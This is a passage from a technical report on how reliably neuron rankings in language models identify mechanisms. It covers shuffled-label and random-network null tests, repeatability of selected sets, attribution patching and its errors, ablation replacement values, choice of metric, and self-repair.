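Neither test gives a profile of exactly zero. With 720 prompts in each set, chance typically shifts a neuron's average by about $\sqrt{2/720} \approx 0.05$ of its usual spread. Across the 6,144 neurons in one layer, these small shifts alone give a profile size of about 4.1, if size is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The shuffled profiles in Wilam's data had a median size of about 4.6.

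Wilam repeated each test 20 times per construct and divided the size of the real profile in layer 12 by the 95th percentile of the null results. For shuffled labels, the median ratio was 10.7 and the lowest for any construct was 7.2. For split halves, the median was 12.8 and the lowest was 6.0.

This is strong evidence that the model responds to some difference between the two sets. It doesn't show that each of the 7,373 neurons in a construct's top 5% responds, because the tests measure only the size of a whole layer's profile. Shuffling also removes every systematic difference between the sets, not just the construct, so a profile caused entirely by the comment marks in one set would easily pass the tests.

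Shuffling the labels can also provide a threshold for individual neurons. The researcher records the highest score from each shuffle and keeps only neurons whose real score exceeds 95% of these maxima. Shuffling changes only the labels, not the activations, so the correlations between neurons stay intact and the threshold accounts for them. If the prompts share templates, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole templates.

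An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of the result comes from the prompts and the architecture alone. Wilam compared checkpoints of the trained OpenCoder-1.5B with two versions of the model that had random weights.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the profile | about 6 | 49–69 |
| Cosine between profiles from two draws of the prompts | 0.71–0.72 | 0.98–0.99 |
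| Overlap of the top 5% between two draws | 28% | 84% |

Training makes a large difference on all three measures, but the untrained results are well above zero. The untrained network's overlap of 28% is more than five times the 5% expected from two random selections of 5%. A linear classifier trained on the activations of the untrained network's neurons also told the two sets apart with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for shuffled labels.

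Random weights can produce such results because they still turn different inputs into different activations. If a comment mark comes before `for` in one set of inputs but not in the other, some neurons with random weights will respond to it consistently. An overlap far above chance is therefore not enough to show that a set of neurons acquired its role in training.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time identified voxels in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many voxels without correcting for multiple comparisons.

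*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, the system is the language model BERT with random weights. The analysis averages the model's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and, without a correction for multiple comparisons, finds patterns that correlate with whether the review is positive. The paper also collects examples from earlier research, such as heatmaps of important pixels that still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights.

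A correction would remove the BERT correlations, as the paper acknowledges. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than a random network would produce. To detect them, the paper proposes running the same analysis on $B$ networks with random weights and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random networks that score at least as high})}{B + 1}.$$

It tries this with $B = 100$ on three kinds of linear probe. The probes use the activations of whole layers, not individual neurons.

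- Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the random networks kept the trained word vectors of the model Pythia-160M and randomised only the blocks. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random blocks, and the trained model did significantly better than that in its final layers.

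Much of the information the probes detect is already in the input. A review that contains "awful" has a different average vector from one that contains "great", even after random layers have transformed both. A probe can use this difference to beat random guessing even on an untrained network, so measuring what training added requires a comparison with a random network. A layer that does no better than its random counterpart may still matter, because a trained model can use information that was already in its input.

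The test works better for a summary of the whole result than for a list of neurons. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which is low enough for a single test. Getting below the Bonferroni threshold for 147,456 neurons would require about three million random networks. A neuron in a trained network also has no counterpart in a randomly initialised one.

The paper mainly concerns a problem that no statistical correction can solve. Suppose two components of a network both copy the input, and the output is active if either of them is. One explanation attributes the behaviour to the first component alone, and another to the second alone. Each component can produce the behaviour without the other, so both explanations fit equally well, however many inputs the researcher collects. They are also equally simple, so the researcher can't choose between them by preferring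 the simplest explanation. The researcher can discover that both components matter only through a different kind of experiment, such as switching on each one separately.

The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how they measure its errors. They would also report its uncertainty and compare it with suitable null results. For a neuron ranking, this could mean resampling the prompts many times and reporting how often each neuron reaches the top 1%, instead of publishing a single list. If the evidence fits several sets of neurons equally well, they would report all of them.

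Rankings can be defended as exploratory, and the paper exempts work that aims only to generate hypotheses. This defence is fair if researchers present the top neurons as candidates for a causal test, but it doesn't cover a claim that the concept is located in those neurons.

### Whether the same neurons come back

Whether a set of neurons is repeatable depends on what changes between selections. The easiest test is to use more prompts of the same kind. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B on coding problems, scoring each by how consistently it contributes to its block's output. They then compared the top 1% of MLP neurons from smaller samples with the top 1% from all 378 problems. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either, was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300. These figures somewhat overstate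 repeatability, because each sample was part of the full set and the index had to reach 1 at 378.

Selecting a set also makes small changes in the scores look larger. In Wilam's data, the profiles from two draws of `for` prompts had a cosine of 0.984, but their top 5% overlapped by only 87%, because a slight change in score can move a neuron near the threshold in or out of the set. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the same problem for circuits, which are sets of important connections between a model's components. They resampled each dataset 100 times and found that the selected circuits varied considerably. They recommend routinely reporting this variation.

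Changing the template is a harder test than drawing new samples from the same one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a scoring method that selects more consistent circuits across samples of the same template. But when GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the two. Averaging over both groups could produce a stable set that describes neither group well.

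Results also differ on how much the selected set changes with the source of the text. *NeST* (2026) looks for neurons that distinguish harmful requests and reports an average Jaccard index of 0.90 between sets selected on two different collections of such requests. Retraining its classifiers with another random seed changed the selection more (an index of 0.77). *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected units that identify AI-written text, with a separate set for each model that wrote the text. The index between these sets ranged from 0 to 0.24, with a mean of 0.073. The mean is about 24 times what random sets would give, but two sets of equal size with that index share only about 14% of their units.

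A highly repeatable set of neurons can still be the wrong one. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares several ways of selecting neurons and reports that the one with the most stable ranking did worst in causal tests. A systematic confound can make a stable selection wrong, because averaging over more prompts reduces random error but doesn't remove a difference that is present in every sample. Suppose a neuron doesn't respond to loops but has a $d$ of 0.5 because the loop prompts are longer than the baseline prompts. Its expected $t$ is 3.5 with a hundred prompts in each set and 11.2 with a thousand, so more data makes the wrong neuron look more significant.

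This neuron would pass the Bonferroni threshold, respond again on held-out prompts and exceed the scores from shuffled labels. It could also pass the comparison with an untrained network if the model learned to track length during training. New templates would expose it only if they removed the difference in length. The neurons Wilam selected for `with` had a similar weakness, since different draws selected nearly the same neurons but matching the surrounding statements changed the set.

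## Why a neuron can differ without mattering, and matter without differing

Suppose a set of neurons has passed every test so far: the baseline was clean, the unit was fair, and the same neurons ranked highest on new prompts. The researcher then knows that these neurons respond to the concept, but not whether the behaviour depends on them, which is the fourth premise. Recordings of ordinary runs can't settle that premise, because it concerns what the model would do if the neurons' activations were different.

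### Responsibility as the effect of an intervention

A neuron is causally responsible for a behaviour to the extent that overwriting its activation changes the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues express this as a formula. Let $x$ be a target prompt, $x'$ a reference prompt, and $L$ a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the correct next token. The effect of neuron $j$ is

$$I_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(x \mid \text{do}(a_j \leftarrow a_j(x'))) - L(x)\,\big].$$

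The "do" means the researcher sets the activation to its value on the reference prompt, then lets the rest of the model run as usual. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of prompts, and the neuron's contribution is the absolute value of $I_j$.

Responsibility in this sense depends on the prompts, the replacement value and the measure. A neuron can affect which city the model names without affecting its grammar. Averaging over prompts can also hide a neuron that matters on only a few of them. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such cases, such as units that responded only to a particular name.

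Researchers often treat three other properties as signs of responsibility. A neuron is selective if its activation differs between the target and baseline prompts, which is what anomaly scores measure. It is decodable if a classifier can tell from its activation which set a prompt belongs to. It is correlated with the behaviour if its activation tends to be higher when the behaviour is stronger. All three are measured only by observing activations. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) criticised ranking neurons by how well a classifier can read a linguistic property from them, and showed that the information neurons encode differs from the information the model uses.

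### A network with three neurons

A very small network is enough to separate these properties. Its input $x$ is 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the target prompt. It has three neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 5x, \qquad h_3 = 1, \qquad y = h_1 \cdot h_3.$$

On the target prompt the output is 1. The last two columns give the output after a researcher changes one neuron on that prompt.

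| Neuron | Baseline | Target | Difference | Output after zeroing | Output after resetting to baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 5 | **5** | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 |

The neuron $h_2$ has the largest difference and no effect, because the output doesn't depend on it. A classifier could still recover the input from it perfectly, and $h_2$ has a correlation of 1 with the output. Normalisation doesn't help, because $h_2$ is always five times $h_1$, so any score that ignores scale is the same for both neurons. A neuron in a real model can also differ without affecting the measured behaviour, either because no later layer uses its output or because it affects something else.

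The neuron $h_3$ has the same value on both prompts, so every score based on a difference ranks it last, yet zeroing it destroys the output. Resetting it to its baseline value changes nothing, because the value was already 1. Zeroing tests whether the output depends on the neuron at all, while resetting tests whether the difference between the two prompts passes through it. An explanation of why the model treats the prompts differently can therefore leave out $h_3$, but a list of everything the behaviour depends on has to include it.

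Some activations in large models closely resemble $h_3$. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the extreme values in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B. Each text produces at most four of them. The largest averaged about 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. When the researchers set these values to zero in layer 2, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. When they used the mean values instead of zero, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.9%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no damage.

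These entries can also mislead in the way $h_2$ does. The largest fluctuates about 470 times as much as an entry of median size, so its raw difference can be large, but replacing the fluctuation with a constant had no measurable effect on the model.

### Neurons that can replace each other

Redundancy, as in the earlier example of two components that both copy the input, affects interventions as well as scores. Add a fourth neuron, $h_4 = x$, and let the output be

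$$y = \max(h_1, h_4).$$

On the target prompt, zeroing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, while zeroing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output.

The reverse happens if the output needs both neurons, as in $y = h_1 \cdot h_4$. Removing either one then eliminates the whole output, so the two effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. The effect of removing a set of neurons therefore doesn't generally equal the sum of their individual effects. Testing all pairs isn't practical in a model with billions of pairs, and more than two neurons may be redundant with one another.

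Researchers can also infer redundancy too quickly. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Instead of neurons, the study used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that restates a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The model was still correct on 98% of prompts after the removal of fifteen features that responded selectively to particular names, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways.

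The figures have a simpler explanation than redundancy. Before any removal, the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by 3.7 on average. Removing one feature reduced this margin by only about 0.7, even on prompts where the feature's own name was the answer. The ten most selective features each responded to a different name, so most of the fifteen probably had little to do with any given prompt. Removing features together would be evidence of redundancy if it reduced the margin by more than the sum of the separate reductions, as in the example with $\max$.

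### Difference times gradient

The difference in a neuron's activation is nevertheless part of its effect. If the activation changes by a small amount, $L$ changes by that amount multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which $L$ rises per unit of activation. Applying this rule to the whole replacement gives, for each pair of prompts,

$$I_j \approx \big(a_j(x') - a_j(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}.$$

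This is attribution patching. The first factor is a difference in activation, which anomaly scores also measure. They leave out the second. For an MLP neuron, which adds $a_j v_j$ to the residual stream, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{\text{next}}}.$$

The gradient with respect to a neuron's activation depends on the direction in which the neuron writes and on how strongly the rest of the model responds to a change in that direction. If the rest of the model doesn't respond, the gradient is zero, however large the difference in activation.

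The product of the difference and the gradient also does not depend on the neuron's arbitrary scale, because rescaling a neuron to enlarge the difference shrinks the gradient by the same factor. The product is already in the units of $L$, so it does not have to be normalized by the baseline spread.

In the three-neuron network, the gradients on the target prompt are 1 for $h_1$, 0 for $h_2$ and 1 for $h_3$. Resetting the neurons to their baseline values changes them by −1, −5 and 0, so the estimated effects are −1, 0 and 0. Zeroing them changes them by −1, −5 and −1, so the estimated effects are −1, 0 and −1. Both sets of estimates are exact because the output is linear in each neuron when the others stay fixed.

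Researchers use such products to shortlist neurons. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines which number Qwen3-4B picks when any number in a range would do. One of its two shortlists multiplies each neuron's change in activation by how much its value vector favours one first digit over another. The researchers then measured each candidate's effect and chose the neuron with the largest. A score based on value vectors counts only a neuron's direct contribution to the output, so it can miss neurons that work through later layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients that include those layers to identify about 100 MLP neurons that are enough to control whether a model's verb agrees with its subject.

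### Where the estimate fails

**Saturation.** The gradient describes the effect of a small change in activation, but replacing an activation may change it by a large amount. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to the function $f(a) = 1 - e^{-5a}$, which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. Between $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ it rises by 0.993. At $a = 1$ the gradient is only 0.034, so the estimated effect of returning to 0 is about a thirtieth of the true effect. At $a = 0$ the gradient is 5, so the estimated effect of moving to 1 is about five times the true effect.

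Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the example, five evenly spaced points give 0.95. This requires one backward pass for each point instead of one in total.

Attention blocks compare a query vector at one position with key vectors at others, then convert the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. They often saturate, meaning that the weights are so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in the scores hardly affects them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

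AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key and uses gradients only for the later steps. This greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that the method missed. It doesn't directly correct the estimates for MLP neurons, although a neuron can still act by changing attention in later layers. How much this matters for MLP neurons is unclear. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that when whole activation vectors were replaced, 90% of the effect remained with the attention weights frozen.

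On inputs of 0 and 1, $\max(h_1, h_4)$ equals $h_1 + h_4 - h_1h_4$. On the target prompt, the gradient with respect to $h_1$ is $1 - h_4 = 0$, and the gradient with respect to $h_4$ is also 0. Attribution patching therefore assigns no effect to either neuron, which is correct for removing one neuron alone but misses the effect of removing both. With gradients from the baseline prompt, it estimates an effect of 1 for each neuron, and these estimates add up to twice the true total.

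**Cancelling paths.** Suppose a neuron directly raises the output by 10, and a later layer responds to the neuron by lowering the output by 9. The neuron's true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimated effect is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true effect.

AtP\* deals with this by calculating the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, then averaging the absolute values. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that responds gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The method divides the total, 11, by the number of layers minus one to get 1. The exact match is a coincidence, but the neuron no longer disappears from the ranking. The method requires one backward pass per layer.

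Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B, comparing a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China. The ranks of the most important missed neurons improved greatly. For two of the three neurons they highlight, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so there must be at least one other cause. Cancellation tends to vary from one pair of prompts to another, and they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many pairs.

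### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head, a unit that copies information between positions, ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect.

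They trace most of the error to the next term in the expansion. If $\delta$ is the change in activation, then

$$I_j = \delta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_j^2} + \dots$$

The second derivative depends on all the layers after the neuron. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

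Using the full second derivative worked better, but not always. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the replacement into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%. For factual recall, errors of 32% to 64% remained even after five steps. The correction gave an improvement of only 2–7% when applied to activations taken after the activation function, as in this report. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the nearly linear effects of these activations.

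They argue that AtP\* is incomplete because its corrections are local. That is fair for the attention correction, but blocking the gradient through other layers isn't local. They also left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works with different units, so their experiments don't show which method is more accurate.

Both studies use the gradient to choose which components to examine more closely. Kramár and colleagues patch the top-ranked neurons one by one, which reveals any whose effect was overestimated. Missed neurons are harder to find, so the researchers also patch random subsets of the remaining neurons and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any neuron they missed.

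### Rankings that disagree

A unit's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. *Faithfulness to Refusal* ranked the rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B's weight matrices, each of which computes one number, by integrated gradients, which estimates effect, and by average absolute activation. Zeroing the lowest 30% in each ranking raised perplexity to 98 with integrated gradients and to 139,874 with average absolute activation, so the activation ranking had placed rows that the model depends on heavily among the least important. This comparison concerns the size of activations and general language ability, not differences between two sets of prompts.

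Rankings by difference can do better than that. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for MLP neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, an estimate of the effect of zeroing each one, then zeroed the top fraction and measured how well the models predicted new sentences in both languages. In nine of the models, they repeated this with neurons ranked by the difference in activation between the languages. The table shows the number of models in which the damage was significantly greater in the neurons' own language.

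| Ranking | Models tested | Chinese neurons | English neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Difference in activation | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The first ranking suggests that models have specialised neurons for Chinese but mostly not for English, while the second makes the two languages look alike. The asymmetry disappears in these counts, although the researchers say it "flips".

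The difference ranking was more successful than the gradient ranking for English, which complicates the case for gradients. This may be because neurons with a large effect on English text also affect Chinese text, while the difference ranking leaves out neurons that are equally active in both. If so, both rankings found neurons that matter, but those from the difference ranking matter to one language in particular. The test used only 12 sentences per language, so some of the changes may be noise.

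The same audit includes a clearer case of selectivity without control. When the researchers fixed the activation of the neuron that responded most selectively to a concept, the model's output got worse but did not turn to the concept. Adding a direction calculated from whole activation vectors did introduce the concept.

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared an observational ranking with one based on exact ablation. Five models had to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. The researchers first identified attention heads that the task depended on, then ranked the individual numbers in those heads' outputs, which they call neurons. The ablation ranking used the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when they zeroed a neuron. The observational ranking used information gain, which measures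 how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt is a retrieval question or an ordinary one.

The two rankings had the same top unit in only one model. In three models the top units were different but in the same head, and in one they were in different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the unit whose ablation had the largest measured effect on the answer was a poor indicator of whether the model was retrieving anything. A classifier that used only that unit reached an AUROC of 0.665, no better than random units, which averaged 0.728.

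Some of this disagreement may come from the design. The ablations zeroed a unit at every position, but information gain was measured only at the last one. Also, if several units separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, which one ranks first is nearly arbitrary, so comparing the top 20 units would have been more informative than comparing only the top one.

In Munigety's experiment, the more selective features tended to have smaller effects. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the correct answer as when Sid was the other name, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of only 19, but removing it caused a drop of 1.16. Across ten features the correlation was −0.56, which is not significant at the 5% level with so few features. The ratio also becomes very large whenever the activation in the denominator is close to zero, and z-scores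 have the same weakness with near-silent neurons.

Another of Munigety's results is more informative, because the features stayed the same and only the wording of the prompts changed. The features' activations remained high, at 27 to 44 compared with 28 to 52 before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For "Adam" it fell from 0.78 to 0.18. The first factor in the product hardly changed, so the model's sensitivity to these features must have fallen, which a selectivity score would hardly have shown.

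### Large effects through selection alone

One objection to ranking neurons by difference times gradient is that it selects those with the largest estimated effects, so patching the top neurons is likely to have a large effect. Finding a few powerful neurons this way would therefore be no surprise even in a network with random weights. If the differences and gradients of 147,456 neurons were independent and normally distributed, the largest product would typically be about 11 standard deviations from zero, compared with about 4.5 for the largest difference.

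The method ranks neurons by the product of gradient and activation difference, not by gradient alone. A neuron with a large gradient but almost the same activation on both prompts gets a low score, and so does a neuron with a large activation difference but a tiny gradient. The highest scores go to neurons that carry the particular change from one prompt to the other.

That is a good reason to prefer the product to either factor, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a random network also has neurons that carry the change between two prompts. If patching confirms a neuron's effect, the effect is real regardless of how the researcher found the neuron. Selection casts doubt only on the further claim that the model has concentrated a concept in a few neurons. To support that claim, a researcher could predict what a particular neuron will do on new prompts, or show that the top neurons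 of a trained network carry a larger share of the change than those of a random one.

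## Removing, replacing and inserting activations

To remove an activation from a model, researchers have to replace it with another number, and the choice of number affects the result. The table lists the usual choices for a neuron $j$, a target prompt $x$ and a baseline prompt $x'$. In each case, the rest of the model then runs normally.

| Intervention | Prompt | New activation | Supports a claim of |
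|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | target | 0 | necessity |
| Mean ablation | target | the neuron's mean over a set of prompts | necessity |
| Resample ablation | target | its value on a random other prompt | necessity |
| Patching, baseline into target | target | $a_j(x')$ | necessity |
| Patching, target into baseline | baseline | $a_j(x)$ | sufficiency |
| Insertion | one without the concept | a chosen value | sufficiency |
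| Scaling | target | $\alpha\, a_j(x)$ | necessity, if $\alpha = 0$ |

A researcher can test a neuron's role in predicting "Rome" by copying its activation between a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a baseline prompt, "The Louvre is in". To test necessity, the researcher saves the neuron's activation from a run on the baseline and writes it into a run on the target. If the model stops predicting "Rome", the original activation was necessary for that prediction. To test sufficiency, the researcher writes the target activation into a run on the baseline and checks whether the model then predicts "Rome".

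Heimersheim and Nanda stress that removing activations and restoring them can give different answers. If a behaviour needs two neurons together, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back. If either neuron is enough, removing only one does not disrupt the behaviour.

A neuron can also be sufficient to produce an output when earlier components do much of the computation. In another of their examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by predicting "Prize". Copying that neuron's activation into a prompt of random words produces "Prize", because the activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Copying the head's output is not enough, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only this test would credit the whole ability to the last neuron.

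### What a replacement adds

Zero seems like the natural way to switch a neuron off, but it can send the rest of the model a strong signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how models judge statements true or false, and they express every replacement value on a common scale. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its opposite, and let $\Delta$ be the opposite's activation minus the statement's own. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

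$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the information about which statement the model was given, and −1 replaces the activation with its value for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the midpoint is 2. On a true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of −2, so the model receives a signal for "false" twice as strong as a real false statement produces. On a false statement, the dose is +2, which exaggerates the correct signal. Replacing the activation with its mean of 2 gives a dose of 0 in both cases.

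*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the activation's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give the model a combination of signals not seen in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. Every constant deletes the same information, so any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

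When attention heads and whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 small were ablated on the name-completion task, most of the damage usually came from the value that replaced the activation. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did, 33.0% of the damage that the mean did and 17.7% of the damage that resampling did. These figures may not carry over to single neurons, which write much less to the residual stream than a block does. But the figures support the warning from Hanna and colleagues that a drop in performance after zero ablation could reflect either the unit's importance or an activation outside its normal range.

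Mean ablation fixes the worst of this problem for neurons with a large, steady activation, but the mean can be a value that the neuron never takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found units whose activations cluster around two non-zero values, so the mean falls between the clusters. They propose using the most common value instead. When they ablated a random half of these attention units in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero.

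Resampling gives a neuron a value that it actually takes on some input. But because the value comes from a different prompt, it can be inconsistent with the activations around it, as when one neuron represents "Paris" and the others represent "Rome". In the same experiment, resampling reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%. Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so the result is better evidence about the effect of a badly matched source than about resampling in general.

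Patching from a closely matched prompt limits such conflicts, because most of the other activations stay compatible with the new one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of making the second prompt. One swaps a landmark for a similar landmark, and the other adds random noise to the landmark's token vectors. Earlier work with noise had located factual recall in the early-middle MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL. The peak patching effect there was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped landmarks. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal processing, and they recommend swapping.

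### The case for zero ablation

Some researchers choose zero ablation deliberately. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation removes both. A test of whether the model can do without a component altogether should remove both. The study therefore treats damage from complete removal as evidence that the model needs the component, but draws no conclusion about how the component normally works.

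Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) give a more practical reason for using zero ablation in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They looked for the neurons behind helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Mean ablation gave much more variable results across their models than zero ablation, so they used zero ablation throughout. This makes the results easier to compare, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

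The objection to zero is weak for many neurons. A ReLU neuron is inactive on much ordinary text, so zero is one of its most common values. The choice between zero and mean ablation also matters little if a unit's mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compared the two ablations on its residual-stream units. In five of seven models, the resulting drops in accuracy had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The means in those models were around a ten-thousandth or less, so the two ablations were nearly the same operation and their agreement is not independent confirmation. In GPT-2, where means were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

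The choice of replacement value can matter much more in a keep-only test, where a researcher replaces everything outside a set of components to see whether the set is sufficient. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that results with zero, mean and resampled values agreed to within seven percentage points when they replaced the selected components. When they replaced all the others, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeroing the rest of the model also removes the parts that work against the prediction, which makes the remaining set look more capable than it is.

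It is sensible to try more than one replacement value, since nobody can tell in advance how much the choice matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats its main experiments with the mean.

### Choosing what to measure

The researcher also has to choose how to measure the behaviour, usually by the probability of the correct token, the logarithm of that probability, or the logit difference. Logits are the token scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token.

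Suppose a model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" has only three possible next tokens, two of them cities. Zeroing neuron A lowers the scores of both cities, while zeroing neuron B raises the score of the wrong city.

| | Logits: Paris, Rome, the | Probability of Paris | Log-probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4, 2, 3 | 67% | −0.41 | 2 |
| Neuron A zeroed | 2, 0, 3 | 26% | −1.35 | **2** |
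| Neuron B zeroed | 4, 3, 3 | 58% | −0.55 | **1** |

Neuron A has a far larger effect than neuron B when measured by probability or log-probability, but it has no effect on the logit difference, where neuron B accounts for half of the model's preference for Paris over Rome. Both results are correct, because neuron A helps the model name a city and neuron B helps it choose which one. The right measure depends on which ability the researcher wants to localise.

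Probabilities also distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A neuron can therefore look unimportant on prompts where the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and important on prompts where the probability is more spread out, even if its effect on the logits is the same. Log-probability has this problem only when the correct answer is already almost certain.

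A probability near zero can't fall much further, so measuring it can miss components that work against the correct answer. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names in the name-completion task, the logit difference detected both heads known to work against the correct answer, and probability detected one. They recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda do too.

But the logit difference also falls close to zero when damage makes all tokens about equally likely, so a broken model can look like one that has lost a particular fact. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. Counting correct answers is the crudest measure, since it detects a neuron's effect only when that effect changes whether an answer is correct.

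### Self-repair

A bad replacement value can exaggerate a neuron's importance, but ablation can also understate it, because the rest of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach a model to cope with missing units. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from that work that the compensation restores about 70% of the ablated part's contribution.

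Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give figures for the best-known case of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help to write the correct name in the name-completion task, and the intact model prefers that name by 2.57 logits. Removing all three reduces the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Munigety's experiment did not test for this sign of redundancy.

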